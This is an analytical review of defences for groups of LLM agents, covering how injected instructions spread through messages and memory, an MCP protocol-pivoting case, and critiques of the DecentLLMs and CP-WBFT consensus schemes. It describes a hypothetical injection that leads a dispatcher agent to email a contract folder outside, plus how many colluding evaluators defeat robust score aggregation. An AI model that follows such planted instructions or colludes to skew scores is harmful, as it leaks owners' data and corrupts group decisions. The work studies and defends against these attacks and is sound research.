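# Defending groups of LLM agents: robust architecture compared with run-time detection

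## How a planted instruction spreads among agents, and the two kinds of defence

An LLM agent is a large language model that has a role, a memory and often tools, such as a database connection or an email account, and acts on the messages and data it receives. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another. Developers build such systems to split up long jobs, so that one agent can search the web while another writes code. If an attacker plants an instruction in one agent, that agent may pass it to the others in the messages they normally exchange.

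Engineers defend against this in two broad ways. One is to design the group in advance so that it still works when some of its agents are bad, for instance by having several agents judge an answer independently or by limiting what each agent may do. The other is to monitor the group while it runs, identify suspect agents or messages, and intervene.

### Agents, graphs and injected instructions

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system by the interaction between its agents, regardless of how many models they run on. Seven agents running on the same model form a multi-agent system if they take part separately, through messages, shared memory, collective decisions or delegated tasks. A single agent that plans, criticises and verifies its own answer falls outside the definition.

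Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among the others and collects their results. The communication graph shows which agents receive messages from which, and its shape is called the topology. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a star, all messages go through a hub, usually the orchestrator. A tree has several layers of hubs. In a complete graph, or mesh, every agent receives messages from every other. The topology determines how many steps a message needs to reach a given agent and which agents are on most of the routes, so it affects how far a bad message can spread.

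Prompt injection is text planted in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker addresses the agent, and indirect when the agent reads the text in a document, web page or tool result while doing another task. Both exploit what Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call "instruction boundary collapse", the agent's failure to separate instructions from the content it is supposed to work on. They treat this failure as a factor that amplifies the spread of malicious information among agents, and the interaction between agents as the main cause. If they are right, a model trained to ignore instructions in web pages could still follow the same instructions when they come from another agent.

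*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) adds two categories that exist only in groups of agents. Inter-agent injection travels in the messages that agents send one another, and cascading injection manipulates the orchestrator. Half of the 14 attack routes in the paper's threat model belong to these two categories, with four inter-agent and three cascading. Of the other seven, three are direct and four indirect.

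A compromised agent is one that the attacker controls or has injected directly, while an infected agent started out honest but messages from other agents corrupted it.

### One document, seven agents

A hypothetical company uses seven agents to prepare a weekly report on its suppliers: an orchestrator, a reader, an archivist, an analyst, a checker, a writer and a dispatcher. The archivist keeps notes that all the others can read. Only the dispatcher has an email tool.

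An attacker hides a sentence in a supplier's PDF asking for the company's contract folder to be sent to an outside address. The reader agent summarises the PDF and lists sending the folder to that address as an open task, worded like the others. The archivist agent files the summary, as it is meant to. Later, the dispatcher agent looks up the open tasks, finds this one from another agent, and sends the folder.

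Each agent's action looks normal on its own, but the apparent origin of the sentence changed along the way. It entered as a stranger's text, became a work item from the reader, then a team record, and finally a task for the one agent with the power to carry it out. Yang and colleagues call these transitions admission, message transfer, state propagation, and authority transfer and action. They trace much the same path in existing research on control-flow hijacking, where outside content passes through trusted agents until it reaches a coder or an emailer with privileged tools. The violation becomes clear only to someone who follows origin and authority across the whole run, so checking one step at a time may reveal nothing wrong.

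Once a planted instruction is saved in an agent's memory, it can outlast its source. Even if the company deletes the PDF and shuts down the reader, the archivist's note will still be there. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes an experiment of this sort with 80 agents, running on several AI models and split evenly among eight virtual worlds for 16 days. Some planted instructions ended up in the agents' memories, and agents returned to one malicious address about 46 hours later, so a check straight after the attack could have found nothing wrong. Some agents recognised the content as dangerous and warned their neighbours, but then went on interacting with it.

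Papadopoulos, Shah, Zimmerman and Lindsey found something similar in an August 2026 preprint, covered in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents*. They bred self-propagating ideas and released them into a chain of agents, wiping the agents' working context between sessions. Some of the ideas survived in files and kept spreading. In the same experiments, though, frontier models were mostly less susceptible, harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

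### A case from deployed software

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner, as a 2026 case involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP) illustrates. MCP is a standard through which agents call tools and data sources. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin describes an attack pattern he calls protocol pivoting in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. In this pattern, an injected instruction enters content that an agent is processing and causes the agent to call an MCP tool against an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a downstream agent, which inherits its trust and deals with an external service under the first agent's identity.

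That is close to the story of the reader and the dispatcher. The earlier preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) traces the problem to protocols designed by separate groups, each with a security model that assumes the protocol operates alone. A company may therefore protect the entry point to each protocol but not the path between them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in software at one end of this chain after reports from Mohiuddin. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a tool server sends a request to an address supplied by an agent without checking where the address leads. Anyone who controls the agent can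 therefore make the server contact internal systems. Google's advisory rates its flaw at 8.0, a high severity, and credits Mohiuddin. Mohiuddin is the only source for the details about JPMorgan and Weaviate.

Some press accounts went further. The French site Developpez, in *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, reported that at each organisation an attacker could have made one agent pass malicious instructions to others. Neither Google's advisory, as Stanciuc describes it, nor the researcher's own document supports this. The advisory concerns the tool server. The document presents the hand-over between agents as a pattern that needs further analysis, and the researcher tested his scanner for such flaws on purpose-built fixtures, leaving production systems for later. Large organisations did publish or run software containing the weak tool at the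 end of the chain, but the evidence for the spread from agent to agent comes from experiments and a plausible account of how the protocols fit together. That evidence is enough to justify building defences, but it is of little use for estimating how often such attacks happen, and Yang and colleagues give the same caution about the research literature as a whole.

### Does the defence need to find the culprit?

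A single test sorts the defences: does the design have to work out who or what is bad before it can help?

A structural defence is a rule, fixed before the run, that limits damage without identifying which agent is compromised. The company in the example could restrict the dispatcher's email tool to a list of approved addresses. The dispatcher then couldn't email the folder to any other address, whether the compromised agent was the reader, the archivist or the dispatcher itself. However, the rule would also block legitimate emails to a new supplier, even when there is no attack.

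A run-time detector observes the running system, flags suspect agents or messages and triggers a response. This response, called remediation, may involve blocking a message, cutting an agent's links, or replacing or repairing the agent. In the example, a detector might flag the reader's summary because it contains a task that no one in the company had set, and hold the message back. Legitimate emails to new suppliers would go through. But if the detector misses the summary, nothing else stops the PDF's instruction from reaching the email tool, and if it flags a harmless summary, the team loses work it needed.

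Work on topology includes both kinds of defence, which causes some confusion because either can fairly be called topological analysis. An engineer who picks a sparse communication graph so that a bad message reaches few agents has built a structural defence, while one who reads the traffic on an existing graph to find agents that are behaving oddly has built a detector. G-Safeguard uses the communication graph to find compromised agents and cut them off, so it is a detector, and Yang and colleagues also list it under detection, attribution and containment.

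Their categories do not always match the culprit test, because they sort defences by what each defence controls. "Trust and interaction-structure control" includes both designs that fix a topology in advance and designs such as DynaTrust, which adjust trust in agents based on their past interactions. A system must judge an agent unreliable before it can lower that agent's influence because of its record, so DynaTrust counts as a detector under the culprit test, even though it alters the structure of the group. Many practical systems will mix the two approaches, and the useful question for those is which part of the protection would remain if every flag were wrong.

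### Five questions for any defence

A buyer can't tell whether a defence works just by knowing whether it is structural or a detector. Yang and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to protect a multi-agent system should answer five questions, which they call a defence contract. The table applies these questions to two imaginary defences for the supplier team: the approved-address list, and a monitor that reads each message before delivery.

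| Question | Approved-address list | Message monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | Email to unknown recipients | Messages that it flags as suspect |
| What does it observe? | The recipient of each email | Messages between agents, but not what an agent later fetches from memory |
| Where does it intervene? | At the last step, before the email leaves | Between the reader and the archivist, before anything enters memory |
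| What does it trust? | The list, and the software that enforces it | Its own judgement, and a complete view of the messages |
| What can it repair? | Nothing; the planted note stays in memory | Nothing that an agent has already stored |

Claims about paths are the most likely to go beyond the evidence. Blocking one step protects the company only if no other route leads to the same harm. Even with the address list in place, the writer could copy the contracts into the weekly report, and some of the report's approved recipients should never see them. Observation and timing also conflict. A monitor that waits to see more of the run has more evidence to judge by, but the archivist may have filed the note by then, and blocking further messages will not remove it.

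Trust is the hardest of the five to pin down, because a group can lose the thing it relies on in the middle of a run. Voting schemes trust in numbers. The theory behind them comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine member is one that may behave arbitrarily, including lying differently to different members. The classical guarantee that the honest members can still agree requires

f < n/3,

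where f is the number of Byzantine members and n the size of the group. With seven agents, f can be at most two. Yang and colleagues use the case of three malicious agents among seven to illustrate a group that has lost the guarantee, although it still has an honest majority, meaning that more than half of its voting members are not Byzantine.

The supplier team shows how a group might exceed the bound. The attacker reached only one agent directly, through one PDF, but the instruction then passed through the reader, the archivist and the dispatcher. If all three went on to vote as the attacker wished, the group would have crossed the bound without any further effort from outside. A designer who promises safety against two bad members out of seven therefore has to explain what prevents more members from turning bad. The promise also assumes that the group stays at seven, but agents may join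 or leave during a run. Of the 44 evaluation works in the survey, 42 avoid this complication by keeping membership fixed.

### Why attack success rates do not compare

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, agents or runs in which an attack achieves its aim. It is the most common security measure in the literature, but papers differ in which of these they count, so their figures can't be compared directly to decide which defence works best.

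Suppose someone runs the supplier team ten times with the poisoned PDF. The reader repeats the instruction in all ten runs, the archivist stores it in six, and the dispatcher sends the folder in two. The attack success rate is 20% if we count runs in which the folder left the company, but 100% if we count runs in which the reader passed the instruction on. If we count agents instead, there are seven in each run, and 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 of the 70 carried the instruction, or 26%. If we exclude the reader because the attacker targeted it, the rate is 8 out of 60, or 13%. If we also don't count the archivist as infected, on the grounds that it only filed a note, the rate falls to 2 out of 60, or about 3%.

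All five numbers describe the same ten runs, but how effective a defence looks can depend on which number is used. The approved-address list would reduce the 20% to zero and leave the 100% unchanged.

Published figures vary in this way. In their survey, Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation and benchmark works. Thirteen of these compute an attack success rate in their own experiments, but they differ in the unit they count and in what they accept as success. A rate of 60% in one benchmark may therefore measure a different event from 60% in another, and Yang and colleagues advise against comparing, ranking or pooling such values unless the definitions match. A rate measured only at the end of a run also doesn't distinguish an attack that failed at the outset from one that spread through five agents before something stopped it. Yang and colleagues suggest including the unit in the metric's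 name (per agent, per message or per run), defining the event, and reporting separately how well the system still performs its legitimate tasks.

A high success rate also doesn't show that having a group of agents made a difference. The reader agent might have leaked the folder by itself if it had held the email tool. To find out, an experimenter has to run the same attack on a single agent and compare the results. The audit found 21 works on attacks for which this comparison could be informative, but only six made it. The other 15 show that the attack succeeded under the conditions tested, but not whether passing messages between agents made the outcome worse than it would have been with one agent.

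## DecentLLMs: independent evaluators and robust averaging

DecentLLMs is a structural defence for groups of agents that answer questions. Some of its agents write answers, others score them, and a formula combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of dishonest scorers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) presents it as a replacement for systems in which a leader agent proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it.

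### Groups with a leader

One such system is BlockAgents, a 2024 framework. As Jo describes it, workers propose answers and evaluators judge them. The evaluators race to assemble a block, a record of their assessments for the group's shared blockchain, and the first to broadcast a valid one becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the leader's block over several rounds, and it passes if a majority votes for it. If it doesn't win a majority within a set number of rounds, the process restarts with a new leader.

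*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Trusted MultiLLMN, a system without separate evaluators. The model that receives the user's question acts as leader and sends its answer to the others. Each of them writes its own answer, compares the two, and votes against the leader only if it judges its own to be better. The leader's answer needs more than two-thirds of the voting weight, including the leader's own, and then a second vote with the same threshold to confirm the result. If the answer falls short, the leader waits and proposes again, or the group elects another leader.

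This system weights each model's vote by combining a score for the quality of its answers with a score for its trustworthiness. Luo and colleagues set the quality scores by asking 15 volunteers to rate ten models, which gave Qwen 2.5 a weight of 0.206 and SparkDesk V4.0 a weight of 0.027. The safety proof is based on the number of models, allowing up to f bad ones among 3f + 1, but votes are tallied by weight. If quality alone set the weights, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o would have a combined weight of 0.381 (own arithmetic), so two bad models out of ten could block every decision. Trust scores might prevent this, but Luo and colleagues drew them from assumed distributions instead of measuring them.

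Jo finds two faults in leader-based designs. First, a bad leader wastes a round, and each new round requires more calls to slow language models, so several bad leaders in a row can delay an answer for a long time. Second, the group votes on one proposal without comparing it with the alternatives. In Jo's illustration, seven agents have answers of different quality, and the agent with the fourth-best answer leads. It votes for its own answer, the three agents with worse answers agree, and the proposal passes four to three although three better answers exist. A two-thirds rule would require five votes, which would still let the third-best answer through. Lee, Yun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, also object to leader-based designs because attackers can manipulate coordination through a leader.

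### How DecentLLMs chooses an answer

In DecentLLMs, the user sends the question to all the workers. Each writes an answer with its own model and doesn't communicate with the others, so an instruction that corrupts one worker can't spread directly to the rest. The workers then send their answers to all the evaluators through a reliable broadcast protocol, which stops a dishonest worker from sending different answers to different evaluators.

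Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, where 20 is best and 10 is neutral. The criteria are whether the answer contradicts known facts, invents facts, strays from the instructions, strays from the context of the question, or contains illogical reasoning. An evaluator's scores for one answer therefore form a vector of five numbers, or a point in five-dimensional space. The evaluators broadcast these vectors to one another so they all work from the same set.

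For each answer, every evaluator then computes the geometric median of the n score vectors A₁, …, Aₙ. This is the point z that minimises

‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖,

where ‖z − A₁‖ is the straight-line distance between z and A₁. An ordinary average minimises the sum of the squared distances instead, which gives extreme scores a stronger pull. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, explain the difference with a picture of forces. Each voter pulls the result towards their own vector with one unit of force, however far away it is, and the geometric median is the point where the pulls balance. An evaluator that gives an absurdly low score has no more pull than one that gives a moderately low score in the same direction. Nor does an evaluator gain any pull by being a better judge, or a more confident one.

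The answer with the highest combined score wins. The formula produces five numbers, but Jo reports a single score out of 100 for each answer, presumably their sum. Each evaluator sends the winning answer to the user, who can accept the answer that most evaluators sent. The evaluators also record the answers and scores on a blockchain. An operator could later use this record to decide which agents to drop, but the protocol works without identifying dishonest agents.

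### A worked example with colluding evaluators

Jo publishes the full score table for one question from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table covers ten workers, one of them Byzantine, and eight honest evaluators running on Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and two sizes of Qwen3. A ninth evaluator colludes with the Byzantine worker, giving that worker's answer a score of 100 and all the others 0. DecentLLMs chose worker 7's answer, which was correct.

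The eight honest evaluators gave worker 7 totals of 66 to 100, adding up to 710. They gave worker 9, the Byzantine worker, totals of 0 to 39, adding up to 181. Jo then added more colluders, up to seven. The table below compares how the two answers score under an ordinary average and under an ordinary median, which is the middle value of the evaluators' totals. Both columns are this report's own calculations from the published totals.

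| Colluders / all evaluators | Average: worker 7 / worker 9 | Median of totals: worker 7 / worker 9 | Geometric median, as Jo reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 9 | 78.9 / 31.2 | 84 / 34 | Correct answer wins |
| 5 / 13 | 54.6 / 52.4 | 82 / 38 | Correct answer wins |
| 6 / 14 | 50.7 / 55.8 | 74 / 38.5 | Correct answer wins |
| 7 / 15 | 47.3 / 58.7 | 66 / 39 | Byzantine answer wins |

In this example, the geometric median still selects a correct answer with six colluders, one more than averaging can tolerate. Its protection weakens before it fails, because with three to six colluders the Byzantine answer already outranked some of the honest workers' answers.

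### Why eight honest evaluators can lose to seven

With seven colluders, the honest evaluators still outnumber them eight to seven. They can lose because their effects on the result partly cancel when they disagree.

Suppose f colluders all report the same vector b. At that point they can resist a pull of up to f units in any direction. Each honest evaluator pulls away from b, towards its own scores, with one unit of force. The geometric median stays at b if

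‖u₁ + u₂ + … + uₕ‖ ≤ f,

where h is the number of honest evaluators and each u is a vector of length 1 pointing from b towards one honest evaluator's scores. Eight honest evaluators pulling in exactly the same direction exert eight units of force and overcome seven colluders. If they disagree enough about which criteria an answer fails, the combined force can drop to seven or less, and then the colluders alone determine the score.

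A constructed example with two criteria instead of five shows how strong the effect can be (own arithmetic). Four honest evaluators give a good answer 20 on the first criterion and 5 on the second, and four others give it 5 and 20, so all eight award it 25 points out of 40. Colluders give it 0 on both. Each evaluator pulls the geometric median toward their own scores with a force of one unit. At zero, the honest evaluators' combined pull is 6.86 units, because they pull in two different directions, so seven colluders can hold the median there. Six colluders lower it to about 4 on each criterion, a total of 8.

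Suppose half of the honest evaluators give a worse answer 0 and 15, the other half give it 15 and 0, so that each gives it 15 points in total, and the six colluders give it full marks. Its combined score rises to 32, against 8 for the good answer, even though eight of the fourteen evaluators are honest and all eight prefer the good answer. With only three colluders among eleven evaluators, the worse answer would still win by about 21 to 19.

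Jo publishes total scores but not the scores for each criterion, so readers can't tell whether the seven colluders in the real experiment fully controlled the geometric median or only shifted it enough to change the winner.

This may seem to conflict with a classical result that El-Mhamdi and colleagues restate, that no colluding minority can move the geometric median wherever it likes. But that result only says that the error has a limit, and the limit can be larger than the whole scoring scale. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), the distance between the geometric median and the honest average is at most

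1 + (n − f) / √(n(n − 2f))

times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. This factor is about 2.5 for six colluders among fourteen evaluators and 3.1 for seven among fifteen. The honest totals for worker 7 already differ by 34 points, so with seven colluders the guarantee leaves room for an error of at least 104 points on a 100-point scale (own arithmetic). An honest majority keeps the error finite, which is useful when the quantities have no natural limit, as in the training of machine-learning models. It doesn't guarantee that the better of two answers will rank higher.

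Changing the formula would help only partly. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a lower limit on the error of any rule for combining vectors. When seven of fifteen members are dishonest, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the honest vectors.

The number of criteria also matters. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stricter guarantee, that the result always lies within the region the honest vectors span. In d dimensions this requires f < n/(d + 1). With five criteria, fifteen evaluators can include only two colluders under this guarantee, but they can include seven if each evaluator submits a single total. The ordinary median in the table therefore still favours worker 7 in the last row, because the eighth of fifteen totals can't be lower than the lowest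 honest total or higher than the highest. For this particular attack, DecentLLMs would have done better to add up each evaluator's five scores first and take the median total.

Jo also states the system's tolerance inconsistently. When choosing the geometric median, Jo gives its limit as f ≤ ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, which permits seven colluders out of fifteen. The protocol's assumptions instead require f < ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, which permits six, and Jo treats the failure at seven as the expected result of exceeding the limit. Jo prefers the geometric median to Krum, another robust way of combining vectors, because it supposedly tolerates more Byzantine members. That reason depends on the limit being seven, since Jo gives Krum's limit as six. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves a result for the geometric median with seven bad vectors out of fifteen, in the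 setting of model training, but it holds only if the honest vectors nearly agree, with their average more than 45 times as long as their typical deviation from it.

### The reported results

For the main accuracy test in 2025, Jo used 100 random MMLU-Pro questions. Up to nine workers ran on open models from the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and the Gemma3 family (1 to 27 billion). The evaluators ran on more capable models, such as those in the score table. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 64% for a two-thirds voting rule and 50% for a majority rule.

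Jo modelled the two lower figures instead of running Trusted MultiLLMN and BlockAgents, and assumed that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still win the vote. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. In a real system the leader would sometimes have the best answer, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of DecentLLMs. The sample is also small, at 100 questions. The seven-point gap is about one standard error if we treat the two results as independent (own arithmetic), although the 21-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

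Jo also does not compare DecentLLMs with a single agent. The evaluators, which included o3, were much stronger models than most of the workers, so some of the 71% may reflect what the evaluators already knew about the questions. A user with access to o3 would want to know how often it answers correctly by itself and whether the other agents improve on that.

Jo reports that DecentLLMs has a consensus latency of about 221 seconds, regardless of the number of Byzantine agents. The latency of the leader-based designs grew almost in proportion to that number. Jo simulated the message patterns of those designs and assumed the worst case, in which the group picks one Byzantine leader after another. The result supports the claim that DecentLLMs avoids this delay, but it is weak evidence of how the systems would compare under ordinary conditions. Jo measures latency from when the evaluators begin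 to exchange scores, so the time needed to write the answers is presumably extra. Jo does not break down the 221 seconds.

### How hard was the attack?

Jo created Byzantine workers by inserting advertisements into normal model outputs and changing numbers at random. Such answers are easy to mark down, and the honest evaluators gave worker 9 an average of only 23 points. Jo acknowledges that the obvious tampering helped, and that the geometric median becomes more vulnerable when honest evaluators disagree.

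The same score table suggests that the evaluators had more trouble with ordinary mistakes. Worker 8's wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, the fourth highest of the ten. Workers 2 and 3 answered correctly but scored lower, at 80.4 and 55.6.

An attacker with an answer like worker 8's would hardly need several colluding evaluators. If one of the nine evaluators gave that answer 100 and every other answer 0, it would beat worker 7's by 82.6 to 78.9 on the average of the totals and by 85 to 84 on their ordinary median (own arithmetic). The published totals are not enough to determine how the geometric median would rank the two answers, but the honest evaluators' scores for them are so close that it would be unwise to rely on it to choose the right one. Because all the evaluators read the same text, wording that misleads one of them may mislead several.

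The worked example with six colluders therefore makes the defence look better than it is. The defence succeeds there because the honest evaluators scored the two answers 66 points apart on average. Where that gap is small, a better way of combining scores can't make up for evaluators that don't recognise the wrong answer.

Jo proposes rounds of debate as a possible remedy, either to improve the workers' answers or to bring the evaluators' scores closer together. Debate might reduce the disagreement that colluders exploit, but it would also let agents influence one another before they commit to an answer or a score. DecentLLMs gets much of its protection from preventing such influence.

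### What the protocol takes for granted

DecentLLMs assumes that agents sign their messages and that the network is synchronous, meaning that messages arrive within a maximum delay everyone knows in advance. These assumptions help explain why it needs only an honest majority, when the classical bound requires more than two-thirds of the members to be honest. A signature proves who sent a message, and the known maximum delay lets the evaluators treat a missing message as a failure instead of continuing to wait. Without that limit, they couldn't tell a slow honest agent from a silent dishonest one. Even on a synchronous network, the time limit for answers is hard to choose because the workers run on models of different speeds. Jo recommends setting it conservatively, which makes everyone wait for the slowest worker.

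The worker and evaluator groups are fixed for the run, and each must have an honest majority. Jo suggests that operators could use the blockchain records to change the membership later, but does not give or test a procedure for this. An attacker who can add evaluators freely could outnumber the honest ones.

The protocol also covers only the choice between finished answers. In the supplier team, evaluators might well reject a weekly report containing a strange request to send the contract folder outside the company. But by then the archivist would have stored the request, and the dispatcher could act on it without a vote.

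## CP-WBFT: votes weighted by confidence

CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance) gives confident agents more influence. In DecentLLMs, by contrast, an evaluator's confidence does not affect its influence on the geometric median. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CP-WBFT finds the right answer in groups of seven agents when six are faulty, whereas the classical limit for seven agents is two faulty ones.

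### Where the one-third limit comes from

Lamport, Shostak and Pease established the one-third limit around 1980, and a group of three shows why it holds. Suppose agents A, B and C must agree whether to pay an invoice, and one of them may be lying. B tells A to pay, but C tells A that B said not to. Either B told them different things or C is misreporting B. A receives the same messages in both cases, so no rule can always lead A to the right choice. A larger group has the same problem once a third of its members are faulty, because it can split into three blocs that behave like A, B and C. Signed messages, which DecentLLMs uses, remove this ambiguity because C can't forge B's signature.

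The limit covers the worst that Byzantine members could do, including coordinated lies. If faulty members behave mildly, a group may cope with many more of them without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also concerns agreement, not truth. Members of a classical system can compare their values, but they can't work out for themselves which one is right.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that classical fault tolerance assumes members whose behaviour is deterministic and verifiable, and a fixed, known number of faulty ones. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and the number of bad agents can grow during a run, as in the supplier team. Chu concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to groups of LLM agents. The limit still applies to these groups, because having less predictable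 honest members doesn't make hostile ones easier to handle.

Even without attackers, agreement is hard for these agents. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference among the numbers and could all message one another for up to 50 rounds. With no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement (67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B). When one to four agents instructed to disrupt the group joined eight honest ones, agreement became rarer, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They seldom settled on an invalid result.

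### The case for sceptical agents

Zheng and colleagues argue that LLM agents can nevertheless be more reliable than classical ones because they are more sceptical. A classical program counts a message without understanding it, whereas a language model can detect errors in its reasoning.

The evidence comes from a pilot experiment with groups of seven agents. For the "traditional" agents, the researchers supplied the answers directly, and these groups tolerated two or three malicious members before they failed. The LLM groups ran on GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-3.5-turbo for the "malicious" agents. With six malicious agents on a complete graph, average accuracy across all seven still rose after they exchanged messages, from 62.86% to 81.43% on ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and from 27.14% to 74.29% on ten questions from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless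 requests.

The unreliable members were worse in the traditional groups than in the LLM group. The traditional groups' starting accuracies, 5/7 and 4/7, imply that their malicious agents were always wrong. In the LLM group, even if GPT-4o-mini solved every mathematics problem, the six GPT-3.5-turbo agents must have solved about 57% of them to produce an average of 62.86% (own arithmetic). Right answers were often in the majority before the agents talked, so an agent could have improved by adopting the majority answer without any scepticism.

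The XSTest result supports the argument better. By the same calculation, the weaker agents started at only about 15% accuracy, so most agents were wrong, yet the right response spread. This required a well-connected group. When the hub of a star network was malicious, average accuracy rose only to 34.29%, and the group gave the right response to one question in ten. The questions were also unusual. One was how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, where the error is presumably refusing to answer. Seeing another agent give a harmless reply may be enough to correct that error, so the result is weak evidence that agents can resist a well-argued falsehood.

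Scepticism can also make agreement harder to reach. Berdoz and colleagues tested this in the number game with groups of Qwen3-14B agents, none of which were Byzantine. The groups reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the instructions didn't mention Byzantine agents, and in 59.1% when the instructions warned that some might be present.

### Two measures of confidence

CP-WBFT tries to turn this supposed ability to judge answers into a number. The simpler method is to ask each agent to follow its answer with a confidence from 0 to 1. A scale guides the agent's choice. For a mathematics problem, 0 to 0.2 means "very uncertain" and 0.8 to 1 means that the agent has verified the solution. This method works with any model, including those available only through a provider's interface.

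The other method reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while processing text. Zheng and colleagues take these from one layer, average them over the words of the answer, and compress the resulting list of 4,096 numbers to 256. A linear probe then computes

C = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the compressed list, w contains a learned weight for each of its entries, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, so C estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

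On test questions, the best probes for Llama 3.1 correctly classified answers as right or wrong 85.3% of the time on GSM8K and 95.2% on XSTest. The figures for Llama 3 were 84.3% and 92.9%. For a third benchmark, CommonsenseQA, the researchers used a small neural network instead of the linear probe, and accuracy was lower, at about 78% and 75% for the two models.

### The two-stage rule

In the first stage, each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours in the communication graph. If a neighbour is more confident, the agent adopts that neighbour's answer. In the second stage, the system groups the agents by the answer they now hold and averages the confidence within each group. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters is used only to break ties.

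"Weighted" is therefore a slightly misleading word. If one agent supports an answer with confidence 0.95 at the second stage and six support another with 0.90, the single agent wins. If the weights were added up, the six would win by 5.4 to 0.95. CP-WBFT can exceed the one-third limit in these experiments because it hardly considers how many agents support each answer.

The main results with the hidden-state probe follow almost directly from the first stage. Only one of the seven agents is honest, and it alone starts with the right answer, so the initial accuracy is 1/7, or 14.29%. If it is also the most confident, it converts each of its neighbours and no other agents. The share of agents with the right answer is then the number of neighbours plus one, divided by seven. The middle columns of the table show this calculation, which is based on this report's reading of the rule, beside the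 results that Zheng and colleagues report. The last column shows stated confidence on the safety questions from XSTest.

| Communication graph | Neighbours of the honest agent | Predicted accuracy | Reported, hidden-state probe | Reported, stated confidence (safety task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 6 | 7/7 = 100% | 100% | 25.71% → 30.00% |
| Star with honest centre | 6 | 7/7 = 100% | 100% | 21.43% → 42.86% |
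| Chain, honest agent not at an end | 2 | 3/7 = 42.86% | 42.86% | 31.43% → 31.43% |
| Star with malicious centre | 1 | 2/7 = 28.57% | 28.57% | 17.14% → 4.29% |

The hidden-state figures are identical on the mathematics, safety and commonsense tasks. The same calculation works for a larger test with one honest agent among fifteen. For a star with a malicious centre, it gives 2/15, or 13.33%, which matches the figure the researchers report. The headline improvement of 85.71 percentage points is the difference between 1/7 and 7/7.

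With this probe, the group's final answer was right every time, even on the star, where only two of the seven agents had the right answer and a majority vote would have chosen a wrong one. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this kind of output with a certificate signed by 2f + 1 distinct members. A group of seven built to tolerate two faulty members would need five signatures, more than the two agents on the star could have supplied. Requiring such a certificate would block some right answers that CP-WBFT accepts, but it would also stop one confident agent from deciding for the whole group.

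### Stated confidence does worse

When votes are weighted by the confidence that agents state, the results depend heavily on the task. On mathematics, average accuracy rose on all seven graphs tested with seven agents, by between 1.43 and 38.57 percentage points. On the safety questions, it fell by 12.86 points on the star with a malicious centre and by 11.43 on the tree. Seven agents answering ten questions give 70 responses, so the number of right responses on the star fell from 12 to 3 (own arithmetic). The sample is small, but the fall is worrying because agents with the right response switched to a wrong one from a more confident neighbour. On the star, each outer agent receives responses only from the central agent, so it cannot compare them with another neighbour's.

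One reason may be the wording of the scale. On the safety task, the agents rated whether they *should* give a helpful answer, with 0 to 0.2 meaning they definitely should not. An agent certain it should refuse would therefore report a very low number. All ten questions in this set were harmless, so the scale should have favoured agents that answered them, but the method still did badly.

The problem extends beyond this wording. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that language models can estimate their own uncertainty to some extent, but not always reliably. The mathematics results are also less impressive than they look. On the complete graph, the agents started at 70% accuracy, so the supposedly malicious agents were right at least 65% of the time (own arithmetic). A plain majority vote might have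 done about as well, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one.

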